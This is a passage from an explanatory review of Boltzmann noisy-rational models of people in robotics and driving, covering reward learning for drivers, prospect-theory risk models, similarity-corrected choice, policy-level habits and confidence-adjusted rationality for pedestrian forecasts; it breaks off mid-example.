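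A local approximation also misses alternatives that are far from the recorded path. A driver who merges in front of a car could have merged behind it, and no series of small, safe changes leads from one path to the other. Sun and colleagues therefore fit separate weights for each manoeuvre and use a further Boltzmann model to give the probability of each one.

Sampling avoids this problem by replacing the integral with a sum over candidate paths. Huang and colleagues generate about 30 paths for each scene by combining a few final speeds with staying in the lane or moving one lane left or right. Wu and colleagues generate collision-free paths, then add speed profiles for both yielding and going first. They spread the samples evenly across the feature space because clusters of similar paths would distort the probabilities, as in Bobu and colleagues' example of near-duplicate routes. Spacing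 the samples evenly reduced the average error from 0.26 m to 0.21 m in free driving. It didn't reduce the error in merging traffic, although it made the recorded paths more probable under the model.

Wu and colleagues compared sampling with three alternatives on recordings from roundabouts. The first was the local approximation, the second replaced the whole sum with the single best path, and the third used neural networks to learn the reward without hand-written features. The table gives the average distance between predicted and recorded paths.

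| Method | Free driving | Free driving, new site | Merging | Merging, new site | Fitting time, free driving / merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 m | 0.74 m | 0.066 m | 0.072 m | 6 / 5 min |
| Local approximation | 0.23 m | 0.90 m | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 60 / 90 min |
| Single best path | 0.29 m | 0.89 m | 0.14 m | 0.17 m | 1,800 / 1,260 min |
| Neural-network reward | 3.73 m | 46.70 m | 1.53 m | 4.69 m | 40 / 30 min |

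The neural networks learned from only 80 recorded paths in free driving and 150 pairs of paths in merging, which Wu and colleagues suggest was too few. The comparison is good evidence that hand-written features help when data are scarce, but it provides little evidence about networks trained on large datasets. Some caution is also warranted about the errors of a few centimetres, because the method considers only paths with the same start and goal as the recorded one.

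### Planning through the driver's response

Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and then planned to stay out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that this approach makes a car defensive and hard to interpret, because the car ignores how its own actions affect other drivers. A car that treats traffic as moving obstacles may wait for a gap that would open if it started to merge.

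Sadigh's thesis, which sets out the method in detail, starts by treating the car and the driver as players in a game, each with a reward that the other doesn't know. Solving this game is impractical with continuous steering and speed, and people don't work out game-theoretic equilibria on the way to work. The method therefore assumes that the driver takes the car's plan for the next few moments as given and picks the best response to it:

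u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here u_R is the car's plan, u_H is the driver's, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. The car carries out the first step of its best plan and then plans again. Assuming that the driver knows the car's plan in advance is a strong assumption, but Sadigh justifies it by the short time span, since a driver can often guess what a car will do over the next moment.

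To improve a plan, the computer needs to know how a small change in it would affect the car's reward, both directly and through the driver:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H*/du_R)

The last factor is the difficult one, because u_H* is itself the result of an optimisation. But at the driver's best response the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it has to stay zero when the car's plan changes slightly. Differentiating that condition gives

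du_H*/du_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose the car moves a distance r into the lane and the driver brakes by an amount h, with reward R_H = −h² − (r − h)². The first term penalizes braking and the second penalizes being crowded. The second derivative with respect to h is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives ½, meaning each extra unit of encroachment produces half a unit of braking. The derivative only describes small changes to one response, so it can't show whether a slightly different merge would make the driver speed up and close the gap.

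Sadigh models the driver as noisy when fitting the driver's weights, using the Boltzmann formula and the local approximation. But the car plans using only the driver's single best response, which leaves out the noise. Multiplying all the driver's weights by ten would not change that response, so the planner does not use the information about noise that the size of the weights contains.

Accounting for noise in the driver's response can change the car's decision. Suppose braking is worth −1 to the driver and holding speed −2, so that at β = 1 the driver brakes with probability 0.73. If merging is worth 1 to the car when the driver brakes and −10 when they don't, its average value is about −2, and the car should wait. A planner that considers only the driver's best response assigns braking a probability of 1 and so values the merge at 1. Replanning reduces the danger only if the car still has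 time to pull back when the driver doesn't brake. Sadigh lists planning with a probabilistic driver model among the next steps.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that a car using this method drove more efficiently than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. They also had the car probe drivers to find out, for example, whether a driver was paying attention.

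### The user study

Sadigh tested the planner with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car, viewing the road from above. The driver's reward came from recordings of one person. In the control condition, the automated car's reward was to make progress and avoid collisions. In the other conditions, its reward also included a term for an effect on the person.

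In the first scenario, the extra term rewarded the car for slowing the person down. The car merged in front of the person, whose squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition (p < 0.0001). In the second, the car straddled two lanes to make the person move over. People went further left when the reward favoured left (p < 0.0001) and further right when it favoured right (p < 0.001). In the third, the two cars met at an intersection. The automated car backed up slightly, and significantly more people then crossed first (p < 0.0001). The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

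The people's responses went in the predicted direction but didn't match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. The study is better evidence that the car can influence people than that its driver model is accurate. Almost anyone will brake if a car pulls in just ahead of them, and a much cruder model would predict that too. The ten participants drove in a simulator, so they faced no physical risk. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, point out that simulators with an overhead view lack the sensation of movement and the sight of a car looming closer, both of which affect how people drive.

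### Tests on recorded traffic

Siebinga and colleagues fitted the same kind of driver model to recordings of highway traffic and compared its predictions with what the drivers did. Only 40% of the predictions had the right manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or following the car in front. The way the model carried out manoeuvres didn't match the recorded driving either.

A predicted path can have a small average distance error and still include a wrong manoeuvre, or even a crash. If a real driver passes close to a truck and the model predicts a path half a metre to one side of the driver's, the error is small even if the predicted path goes through the truck. This is a reason to interpret the distances in Wu and colleagues' comparison cautiously.

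Siebinga and colleagues tested the version of the model that predicts a single best response, so the poor result doesn't count against every noisy-rational driver model. The features may also have contributed to the errors. The penalty for closeness has a maximum, so a strong enough preference for speed can outweigh it, and the modeled driver will then drive through another car. Siebinga and colleagues didn't test how much the errors would harm a particular self-driving car, and some controllers might work despite them.

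Huang and colleagues got better results with a full Boltzmann distribution over candidate paths. They used recordings of 100 vehicles on a Los Angeles highway, half of which changed lanes. They cut each drive into 50 five-second pieces, 35 for fitting and 15 for testing. The error was the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable predictions. It averaged 2.07 m when each driver had their own weights and 2.68 m when all drivers shared one set. A standard pair of traffic models for following other cars and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 m, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 m.

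These figures make the reward-based model look better than it is, for several reasons. It made three guesses, whereas the simpler models made one. The candidate paths all stayed in the driver's lane or moved to a neighbouring one, so the model couldn't predict that someone would drive off the road. Each drive lasted only 50 to 70 seconds, so 50 five-second pieces must overlap, and the test pieces for a driver probably shared some seconds with the pieces used to fit that driver's weights. The model was also given the actual paths of the surrounding cars, except where the driver's move affected them. When Huang and colleagues replaced these paths with forecasts, the error with personal weights rose to 2.32 m, while the error with shared weights hardly changed, at 2.72 m.

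Removing interaction between cars from the model, by dropping the feature for the braking that a driver imposes on others, raised the error from 2.07 m to 2.20 m with personal weights and from 2.68 m to 3.41 m with shared ones. So drivers seem to take some account of how much they make others brake, or at least to behave as if they did.

In another version, the surrounding cars kept to their recorded paths whatever the driver did. This slightly improved the fit to the training data but raised the test errors to 2.15 m and 3.17 m, probably because many candidate paths end in a crash if no other car can brake. On a real road, other drivers would have made room for many of those paths. In this version, the driver's real choice looks good only because the alternatives are so bad, so the weights reflect the driver's preferences less well.

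### Comparisons with learned predictors

By 2020, according to Huang and colleagues, neural networks were already the dominant method for predicting where vehicles would go. Whether they beat a reward-based model depends on which errors matter most. Sun and colleagues tested both on 54 recorded merges onto a California highway, with 80 others for fitting. They cut the test recordings into 2,000 short pieces, and each model assigned probabilities to four possible manoeuvres, one of which was the real one. Lower scores are better:

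| | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | Reward-based model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error on the real manoeuvre | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive moves | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Missed dangerous moves | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

A hidden Markov model is an older statistical method that infers a driver's unseen state from a sequence of movements. The reward-based model did worst at giving high probability to what the driver did, but best on the other two measures. It has the best total only because Sun and colleagues simply add the three scores. Someone who cared mainly about the most likely manoeuvre would choose the neural network.

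Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019), in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors*, combined the two approaches. They trained a neural network on four-fifths of 1,120 recorded encounters at a roundabout and tested it on the rest. It predicted the two cars' positions one second ahead with average errors of 0.51 m and 0.70 m. They then created four slightly unfamiliar scenes by changing one car's speed. In one scene, all of the network's predicted futures ended in a collision, and in another, more than half did. These predictions were implausible because either driver could have avoided the crash by braking in time.

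Hu and colleagues' remedy keeps the network's predictions but adjusts their probabilities. They add copies of the path with the lowest cost under a fitted driver's reward, weight every path by exp(−cost), and draw a new sample. In one chosen scene, the share of predicted futures with a collision fell from 0.7 to 0.3. They wanted some collisions to remain as a warning, since real drivers make dangerous mistakes. But the share depends on how many copies they add, and it falls to zero with enough of them. The test doesn't establish that 0.3 is closer to the true risk than 0.7.

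### Accurate predictions and useful ones

Scores on recorded traffic measure how accurate predictions are, but a car needs predictions that lead to good plans. Swamy and colleagues compared driver models by measuring the quality of the resulting plans. In their tests with simulated drivers, the reward-based learner needed the least data when its assumptions were correct.

The task was hard to do well without influencing the other driver. The robot car started in the middle of three lanes, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. The other driver was behind it, in the left or middle lane. The robot could earn the most reward by moving left in front of that driver, who would slow down to make room. It made less progress if it waited for the driver to pass.

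Swamy and colleagues first trained the reward-based model and the neural networks on a driver with no other cars around. The two types then made very similar predictions but led to different plans. The reward included a penalty for being close to another car, so the reward-based model predicted that the driver would slow down if the robot moved over. The neural networks were trained on no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so they predicted almost no response, and the robot waited.

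Letting the robot collect its own data didn't solve the problem. Its model predicted no response from other drivers, so it never tried to merge in front of them and never saw anyone make room. The network matched the reward-based model only after Swamy and colleagues gave it examples from a robot that already had the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. They also tried model-free learning, in which the robot learns what to do by trial and error without predicting the driver. This needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse, partly because the robot also had to learn how cars move.

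They then changed the simulated driver so the reward-based model's assumptions were wrong. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, or swerved away whenever the robot angled towards their lane. One panicked and stopped if a car followed too closely, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The reward-based learner did better at first with all of them. With more data, the neural network caught up in most cases but didn't overtake it.

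With the aggressive driver, the reward-based model performed best because it overestimated how much the driver would slow down, which led the robot to merge in front. Given how much the driver actually slowed down, the merge was worth it over the whole drive, but not over the few steps that the robot's planner looked ahead. A more accurate prediction would therefore have made the robot wait and earn less reward.

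A similar effect helped the reward-based model when Swamy and colleagues trained the models on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones. It generally transferred better. It kept predicting that the new drivers would make room, and several of them were slower, which made merging in front of them easier. The neural network's predictions got worse because the new drivers' movements were unlike its training data.

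A small forecast error can lead to a worse decision than a large one, because an error matters only if it changes the plan. In the merging example from earlier in this section, the car gains 1 if the driver brakes and loses 10 if they don't, so merging is worthwhile only if the chance of braking is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.3 is badly wrong, but the car still waits, which is the right choice. If the true chance is 0.90, a forecast of 0.93 is almost right, but the car merges when it should wait.

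In an earlier version of their experiment, Swamy and colleagues had the robot come up behind a driver to make them change lanes. They dropped that task because most wrong predictions still produced the right plan, so the task couldn't separate good models from bad ones. Sadigh's first scenario has the same problem because a car that pulls in ahead will slow most drivers down, whichever model of them the planner uses.

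Swamy and colleagues expect that neural networks would usually outperform the reward-based model with enough of the right data, and that in other tasks the reward-based model's mistakes could make a short-sighted planner worse. Their results also depend on the reward used to score the robot, which favoured progress and so counted a forced merge in front of an aggressive driver as a success. On a real road, a car that merged because it wrongly expected such a driver to give way would be safe only by luck.

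## Where people depart from the model

A designer can correct some bad forecasts by changing β. If drivers brake less reliably than the model predicts, a lower β makes the forecast less certain, and the merging car waits. Other errors remain at every value of β, which makes them cases of misspecification. The reason lies in the odds that the formula gives one option over another:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β [Q(a) − Q(b)])

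People's behaviour can break three of the model's rules. Because β is never negative, the worse of two options is never more likely than the better one. Options of equal value are equally likely at every β, and the odds don't depend on what the person did last time.

### Risky choices

Suppose someone can take $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130. The gamble pays $104 on average. If a dollar is one unit of reward, the formula gives the sure option the probability

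P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(4β))

The model's probability of choosing the sure money is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.40 at β = 0.1 and 0.02 at β = 1. But people tend to take the sure money. If 70% of them do, the closest the model can get is 50%, at β = 0. A robot that estimated β from these choices would conclude that people choose at random, although most of them made the same choice.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested this in situations a robot might meet. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late, and they would be fined for that too. In one version the light turned red 95% of the time, and in the other 5%. People were given either no figure for the risk, the exact percentage, or a record of earlier cars (in the 5% version, the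 light had turned red for 19 of the 380 that accelerated). They had eight seconds to answer in some trials and unlimited time in others.

Most people chose to stop in every condition. Stopping was the better choice in the 95% condition, but accelerating had the higher expected reward in the 5% condition. When one option was better by a wide margin, people picked it in 93% of trials. Allowing β to be negative wouldn't help, because the model would then predict that people prefer the worse option in those trials too.

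The yellow-light test doesn't isolate how people handle risk. A driver may stop because running a red light is illegal and dangerous, which the fines don't reflect. Also, people who weren't given a figure for the risk couldn't know that stopping was the worse choice.

In their second task, Kwon and colleagues used points instead of fines. A person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Fifty people watched five videos of each tower online and then chose one. A large majority chose the stable tower, even though it was worth less on average and took more effort to build.

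### Prospect theory as a replacement

Kwon and colleagues replaced the expected reward with a value from cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose between gambles. A reward R counts as

v(R) = R^a for a gain, and −λ(−R)^b for a loss

With a below 1, the step from $100 to $130 counts for less than the step from nothing to $30. With λ above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The theory also distorts probabilities:

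w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. Losses use the same function with δ in place of γ. If a gamble has several possible gains, w is applied to the probability of doing at least as well as each one, and each gain's weight is how much w rises when that gain is included. The option's value is the sum of the weighted values, and it goes into the Boltzmann formula as before. The new model keeps β and adds five parameters, and it reduces to the ordinary noisy-rational model when all five equal 1.

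Tversky and Kahneman's estimates were 0.88 for a and b, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these numbers, an 80% chance counts as 0.61, $130 as 72.5 and $100 as 57.5. The gamble is then worth 44.0, less than the sure option's 57.5, and at β = 0.1 the model gives the sure option a probability of 0.79.

With the same textbook parameters, prospect theory predicts that people in the cup task will choose the unstable tower, but most chose the stable one. The theory weights a 20% chance as 0.26 and values 105 points at 60.1, so the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Kwon and colleagues avoided this error by fitting the parameters to their own participants' choices.

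The fitted prospect-theory model matched the choices much better than the noisy-rational model in the cup task and at the light that rarely turned red. The two did equally well at the light that usually turned red. But Kwon and colleagues appear to have scored both models on the same choices used to fit them, and a model with six free parameters can match almost any split between two options. The p-values are also weaker evidence than they look, because they seem to compare 30 sampled fits of each model rather than 30 or 50 people. These results show that the noisy-rational model can't represent the choices, but not that prospect theory would predict new ones.

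A smaller experiment in the appendix comes closer to that. Seventeen people played two maze games without knowing which of two sets of rewards applied. One set had a 95% probability and the other 5%. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's path in one game and tested them on the other. Prospect theory predicted the new paths better (p < 0.05).

The maze results also help rule out a simpler fix, which is to assume that people value money by its square root. That assumption explains the preference for a sure $100, because it makes the sure option worth 10 and the gamble 9.1. But in the test maze, 12 of the 17 people chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2. That gamble is already worse on average, and taking square roots makes it look even worse. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the gamble is worth 2.24 and the sure points 1.84, because a 5% chance counts as 13%.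 In another part of the maze, 15 people avoided a 5% chance of losing 10 points even though the risky route was better on average, which the same parameters also predict.

Kwon and colleagues had ten people build towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a robot that used the noisy-rational model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational model predicted the unstable one, so the robot using it often reached for a cup the person wanted and had to plan again. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). They also found the work more efficient, but their preference for that robot was not quite statistically significant. A robot that counted which tower people usually built would probably have done as well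 in this task.

### Later tests of risk models

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten people who held the handle of a tabletop robot and had half a second to reach a target. The robot either pushed the handle towards the target or shoved it sideways. A screen showed the probability of a shove, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Before the movement began, people could relax or brace by pushing in the direction opposite to the shove.

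Five people almost always braced, whatever the risk, and the other five braced more often as the risk rose. Lin and colleagues fitted each person's choices with both prospect theory and logistic regression, a standard statistical curve for yes-or-no choices, and got similar curves. The prospect-theory parameters for how people distort probability changed a lot with the starting point of the fit, so they are weak evidence of how each person saw the risk.

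Logistic regression was only a statistical baseline in that study, but in this task it has the same form as the noisy-rational model. Let success be worth 1, failure −1 and the effort of bracing −C. Bracing is then worth 1 − C and relaxing 1 − 2p, which gives

P(brace) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − C)))

This is a logistic curve in p, with slope 2β and intercept −βC. So for the people who weighed the risk, a noisy-rational model with a person-specific penalty for effort did about as well as prospect theory.

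The model works less well for the people who always braced. For four of those five, the fitted intercept was above zero, which would mean that bracing has a negative cost and is worth doing even when there is no risk. One participant explained, "I trust myself more than the robot", which suggests that this person wasn't acting on the risk shown on the screen. Some people also said they relied on what happened in earlier trials. A model of what people believe about the robot might help more here than a new way to weigh probabilities.

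The other recent tests used simulated people. In Smith and Zhang (2025), *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, an agent that inferred its partner's attitude to risk coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, had simulated users compare the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians, where each action could lead to many outcomes. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed prospect theory recovered a better reward than one that assumed expected reward, which could account for the users' caution only by distorting the reward. When the users went by expected reward, the expected-reward learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made it less efficient with data. The study does not show which kind of user real people resemble.

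### Near-identical options

In the first section, adding two near-copies of the right-hand path around an obstacle cut the predicted chance of going left from 0.5 to 0.25. Because every path has the same reward, the predicted chance of going left with n paths on the right is 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of β.

Bobu and colleagues proposed a model called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each path's weight by the number of paths like it:

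P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over all available paths, including ξ itself. The similarity s is 1 for two paths with the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the features diverge. The width of the curve sets how different two paths must be to count as separate options. If the three paths on the right are identical, each has a sum of 3, so together they weigh as much as the left path, and the left path's probability stays at 0.5. If the similarity between them is only 0.5, each has a sum of 2, and the left path's probability falls to 0.4.

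The model adapts an idea from economics, in which a person first picks a quality they want and then chooses among the options that have it. A driver might first decide to go round the right side and then choose an exact path.

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on two groups of people, using the first to measure any existing preference for going left. That group saw a grid with one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left. The second group saw the same grid with two more equally long paths on the right. If the second group has the same left-right preference, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of them will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

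The Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the choices (p < 0.05), but the LESS prediction didn't (p = 0.4). The second group had only 37 people, so the data are compatible with values from about 25% to 57%. The test also treats the Boltzmann prediction of 23% as exact, although it depends on the choices of the 40 people in the first group. The LESS prediction is closer, but the study can't show that it is right. Neither model predicted that people would like one of the three right-hand paths more than the others.

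### How duplicates distort what a robot learns

The same problem affects inference. Suppose a robot doesn't know which side a person prefers, and the preferred side is worth 1 more than the other. There is one path on the left and three identical ones on the right, β is 1, and the robot starts by giving each preference a probability of 0.5. If the person takes the left path, the robot's belief that they prefer the left rises to 0.81 under the Boltzmann model. If they take one of the right-hand paths, its belief that they prefer the right rises only to 0.63. Under LESS, the robot's belief that the person prefers the side they took rises to 0.73 whichever side it is.

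A robot that uses the Boltzmann model learns too much from a path with few similar alternatives and too little from a path with many. A robot arm, for example, has few similar paths through a narrow gap between two obstacles and many through open space.

In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was better when the robot assumed the model that had produced the demonstrations. For demonstrations produced by LESS, assuming LESS still gave better inference when the simulated people judged similarity by features the robot didn't know about.

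Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug while keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. The robot can't list every possible path, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. The researchers repeated the inference with ten different samples to see whether the result changed.

In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the simpler Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no significant difference with enough computing power to sample 300 or 1,000. When the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that one or two unusual paths then dominate the inference, so the robot keeps reaching the same answer. That answer may be wrong, but nobody could check because the participants'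 true preferences were unknown.

LESS needs a list of features for judging similarity, and the robot must compare every sampled path with every other. Wu and colleagues got part of the same benefit in their driving model by spacing the sampled paths evenly, without changing the choice formula. Reward learning for language models has a related problem, because many candidate answers are paraphrases of one another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a way to reweight the training data so that the learned reward stays stable when near-duplicates are added to the data. Because those duplicates are in the training data, this doesn't test how people choose between similar paths.

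### Habits

Suppose someone walks to work every day by a route that isn't the shortest. Given a known reward, the noisy-rational model predicts the shortest route with the same confidence on the fifth day as on the first, regardless of which routes the person took in between. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) explains that the model treats each action as independent of earlier ones, given the person's current location. It therefore treats every departure from the best route as a new random error.

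Lowering β makes the habitual route less surprising, but it can't make that route the most likely one. The robot could instead revise the reward to say that the person likes the longer route, but it might then mistake a habit for a preference, as in the earlier example of the person who takes taxis. The same problem arises when joystick users keep pushing against a robot's help.

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies. A policy π is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, including how often to do each thing:

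P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. Policies with higher J(π) are more likely, and the robot watches a person to narrow down which policy they follow.

For example, suppose a person chooses each day between two routes worth −1 and −2, and their policy is either to take the better route 90% of the time or to take the worse one 90% of the time. If J is the average reward per day and β is 1, the first policy has a probability of 0.69 and the second 0.31, so the chance that the person takes the worse route on the first day is 0.35. If they do, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 0.74 for the second day, and if they take it again, to 0.88 for the third. The ordinary model predicts 0.27 every day.

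Real tasks have far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, with each list representing a different policy. They trained it to produce policies that do well and vary from one another. They then drew 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from all their previous ones. The method uses no recordings of people, but it does require a known reward.

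The test data were recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy model predicted them nearly as well as an imitation model, a network trained to copy other people's recorded games.

An appendix reports that most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. A three-minute game has about 1,200 steps, or one every 0.15 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to make a fresh decision at each step. A model that assumes constant purposeful action will do badly on such data for reasons that have little to do with habit, which complicates the comparison with chance. With the "stay" actions removed, the noisy-rational model did better, though the policy model and the imitation model still outperformed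 it. A version of the policy model without reward information also scored well at first, mostly because it kept predicting "stay", but did poorly once those actions were removed.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot players to cooperate with each model and paired them with a simulated person. Players trained with the policy model did consistently better than those trained with the noisy-rational one. But players that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as players that couldn't. The gain may therefore have come mostly from practising with many kinds of partner rather than from learning any one partner's habits.

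Simulated partners are a weak test. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that an agent trained against a simulated person can exploit such a test without being any better with real people. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that, in experiments with real Overcooked players, an agent that predicted its partner's behaviour and acted on the prediction had the highest average score in all five kitchens. For example, if it expected the person to deliver the finished soup, it would start on the next one. This result supports trying to predict what partners will do, although the agent didn't use a distribution over policies.

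Some repeated mistakes come from limited planning. A person may miss a better goal because finding the way to it takes too long, and the noisy-rational formula leaves this out because it depends only on each action's true value. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace β with an estimate of how long a person searches before acting. In a test with simulated maze walkers who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, their model recovered the differences, while the Boltzmann model assigned all the walkers much the same β. This test favoured the new model because the walkers followed its assumptions. On records of human chess games and of people describing colours to each other, the new model matched or beat the Boltzmann model. Its drawback is that the designer must guess how people search.

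### What the simple model has in its favour

Each of these replacements needs more information or training than the noisy-rational model. Prospect theory needs the probability and reward of every outcome, plus five parameters that may differ from person to person. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with little data could overfit these parameters. Training the policy model for a single kitchen took 500 rounds of 100,000 game steps each. A robot using the noisy-rational model needs only a reward and β, and it can work with little data, as reward-based prediction did in the simulated comparison of driver models.

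This defence is weaker if models can learn a lot from a little human data. *AssistanceZero* (2025) compares eight models of people building houses in the video game Minecraft. The imitation models learned from just 18 recorded sessions with five people. The table gives results for four of the models and for real players. Cross-entropy is the average of −log P for the actions people took, so lower is better.

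| Model of the player | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 min | After 10 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Reward-based planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 80% |

If the logarithms are natural, the imitation model typically gave a player's action a probability of about 0.15, and the noisy-rational model gave it about 1 in 200,000. The formula alone can't explain a score this poor, because at β = 0 the model gives every action the same probability, which would score better than 12.23 unless players had more than 200,000 actions to choose from at every step. The β implied by the training was probably much too high for real people, which also fits how fast the model built.

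Lowering β would make the model less confident, but it wouldn't teach it what people usually do. Imitation has the opposite weakness, because small errors add up and the house goes up too slowly. The combined model looks for actions that earn a high reward while staying close to what the imitation model expects. In its standard mathematical form, this is

P(a) ∝ P_imitation(a) × exp(β Q(a))

If the imitation model has no preference between actions, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula. The added factor can represent pauses and habits, and the exponential makes actions that help the player reach the goal more likely.

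*AssistanceZero* uses the combined model to train an assistant that helps without seeing the plan of the house. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. No one played with an assistant trained on the noisy-rational model, so it isn't clear how much the better model of people contributed.

### Were the replacements adopted?

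Robotics research has mostly kept the exponential formula and changed what goes into it. The prospect-theory models above still use a Boltzmann distribution for the final choice. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) discusses several ways to model drivers, including prospect theory and models in which a driver gathers evidence until it is strong enough to act on. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on robots that learn from a few demonstrations, uses two Boltzmann distributions, one for the person's choice of strategy and another for how well they carry it out, each with its own β.

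Other work varies β from one judgment to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for training language models on people's comparisons of answers. When a bias has probably affected a comparison, a lower β makes the system learn less from it. This limits the bias's effect but doesn't recover what the person would have said without it.

Bobu, who led the work on LESS, was still modelling demonstrations with the Boltzmann formula in 2026. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature of a task its own β:

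P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i f_i(ξ))

Here f_i is a feature, such as the distance to a laptop, and θ_i is how much the person cares about it. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may watch the laptop closely and forget their own distance from the mug. A model with a separate β for each feature can describe this by setting the neglected feature's β to zero, which a single β can't do because it makes every feature equally noisy.

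The robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether a person forgot about a feature or doesn't care about it, because only the product of β_i and θ_i affects the probabilities. Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot show the person two movements that differ in the neglected features, tell them which features to look at, and ask which movement they prefer. In their user study, both the choice of questions and the explanations significantly improved the robot's estimate of what people wanted.

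## Adjusting the rationality coefficient while a person walks

A robot that meets someone in a hallway has a second or two to forecast where they will walk, using a map and the few steps it has seen, so it can't show them two movements and ask which they prefer. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) makes this forecast with the maximum-entropy method previously used to learn taxi drivers' preferences. The model uses earlier walks to estimate how strongly people avoid each feature of their surroundings, so it can forecast walks after someone moves a table, or in a different building. The robot then plans a path that balances its own travel time against the disruption to pedestrians.

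A forecast of this kind can fail when the map is incomplete. Suppose a person walking to a door swerves left to avoid coffee on the floor that the robot can't see. With a high, fixed β, the model treats each sideways step as very unlikely and keeps forecasting a straight walk to the door, so the robot may plan to pass on the left, where the person is about to be. A low, fixed β spreads the forecast out, but then the robot makes wide detours even around people who are walking straight. Relearning the costs on the spot isn't practical, because a few steps by one person are too little data.

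### Reading β as confidence in the model

In 2018, Fisac and colleagues proposed adjusting only β. They treat β as the robot's confidence in its model, based on how well the model explains what the person is doing now. The robot re-estimates β after every movement. They also assume that the person expects the robot to keep out of the way, so the robot can't count on the person's help.

The robot maintains a probability distribution over about ten candidate values of β, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. After each of the person's movements, it updates this distribution with Bayes' rule, as it would a distribution over goals, using the Boltzmann probability of the movement at each β. With so few values, a computer can do this in real time.

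Take a person who is far from their goal and can step towards it, sideways or away from it. Counted in steps, these moves add detours of 0, 1 and 2, so their values relative to the best move are 0, −1 and −2. With just two candidates for β, the formula gives these probabilities:

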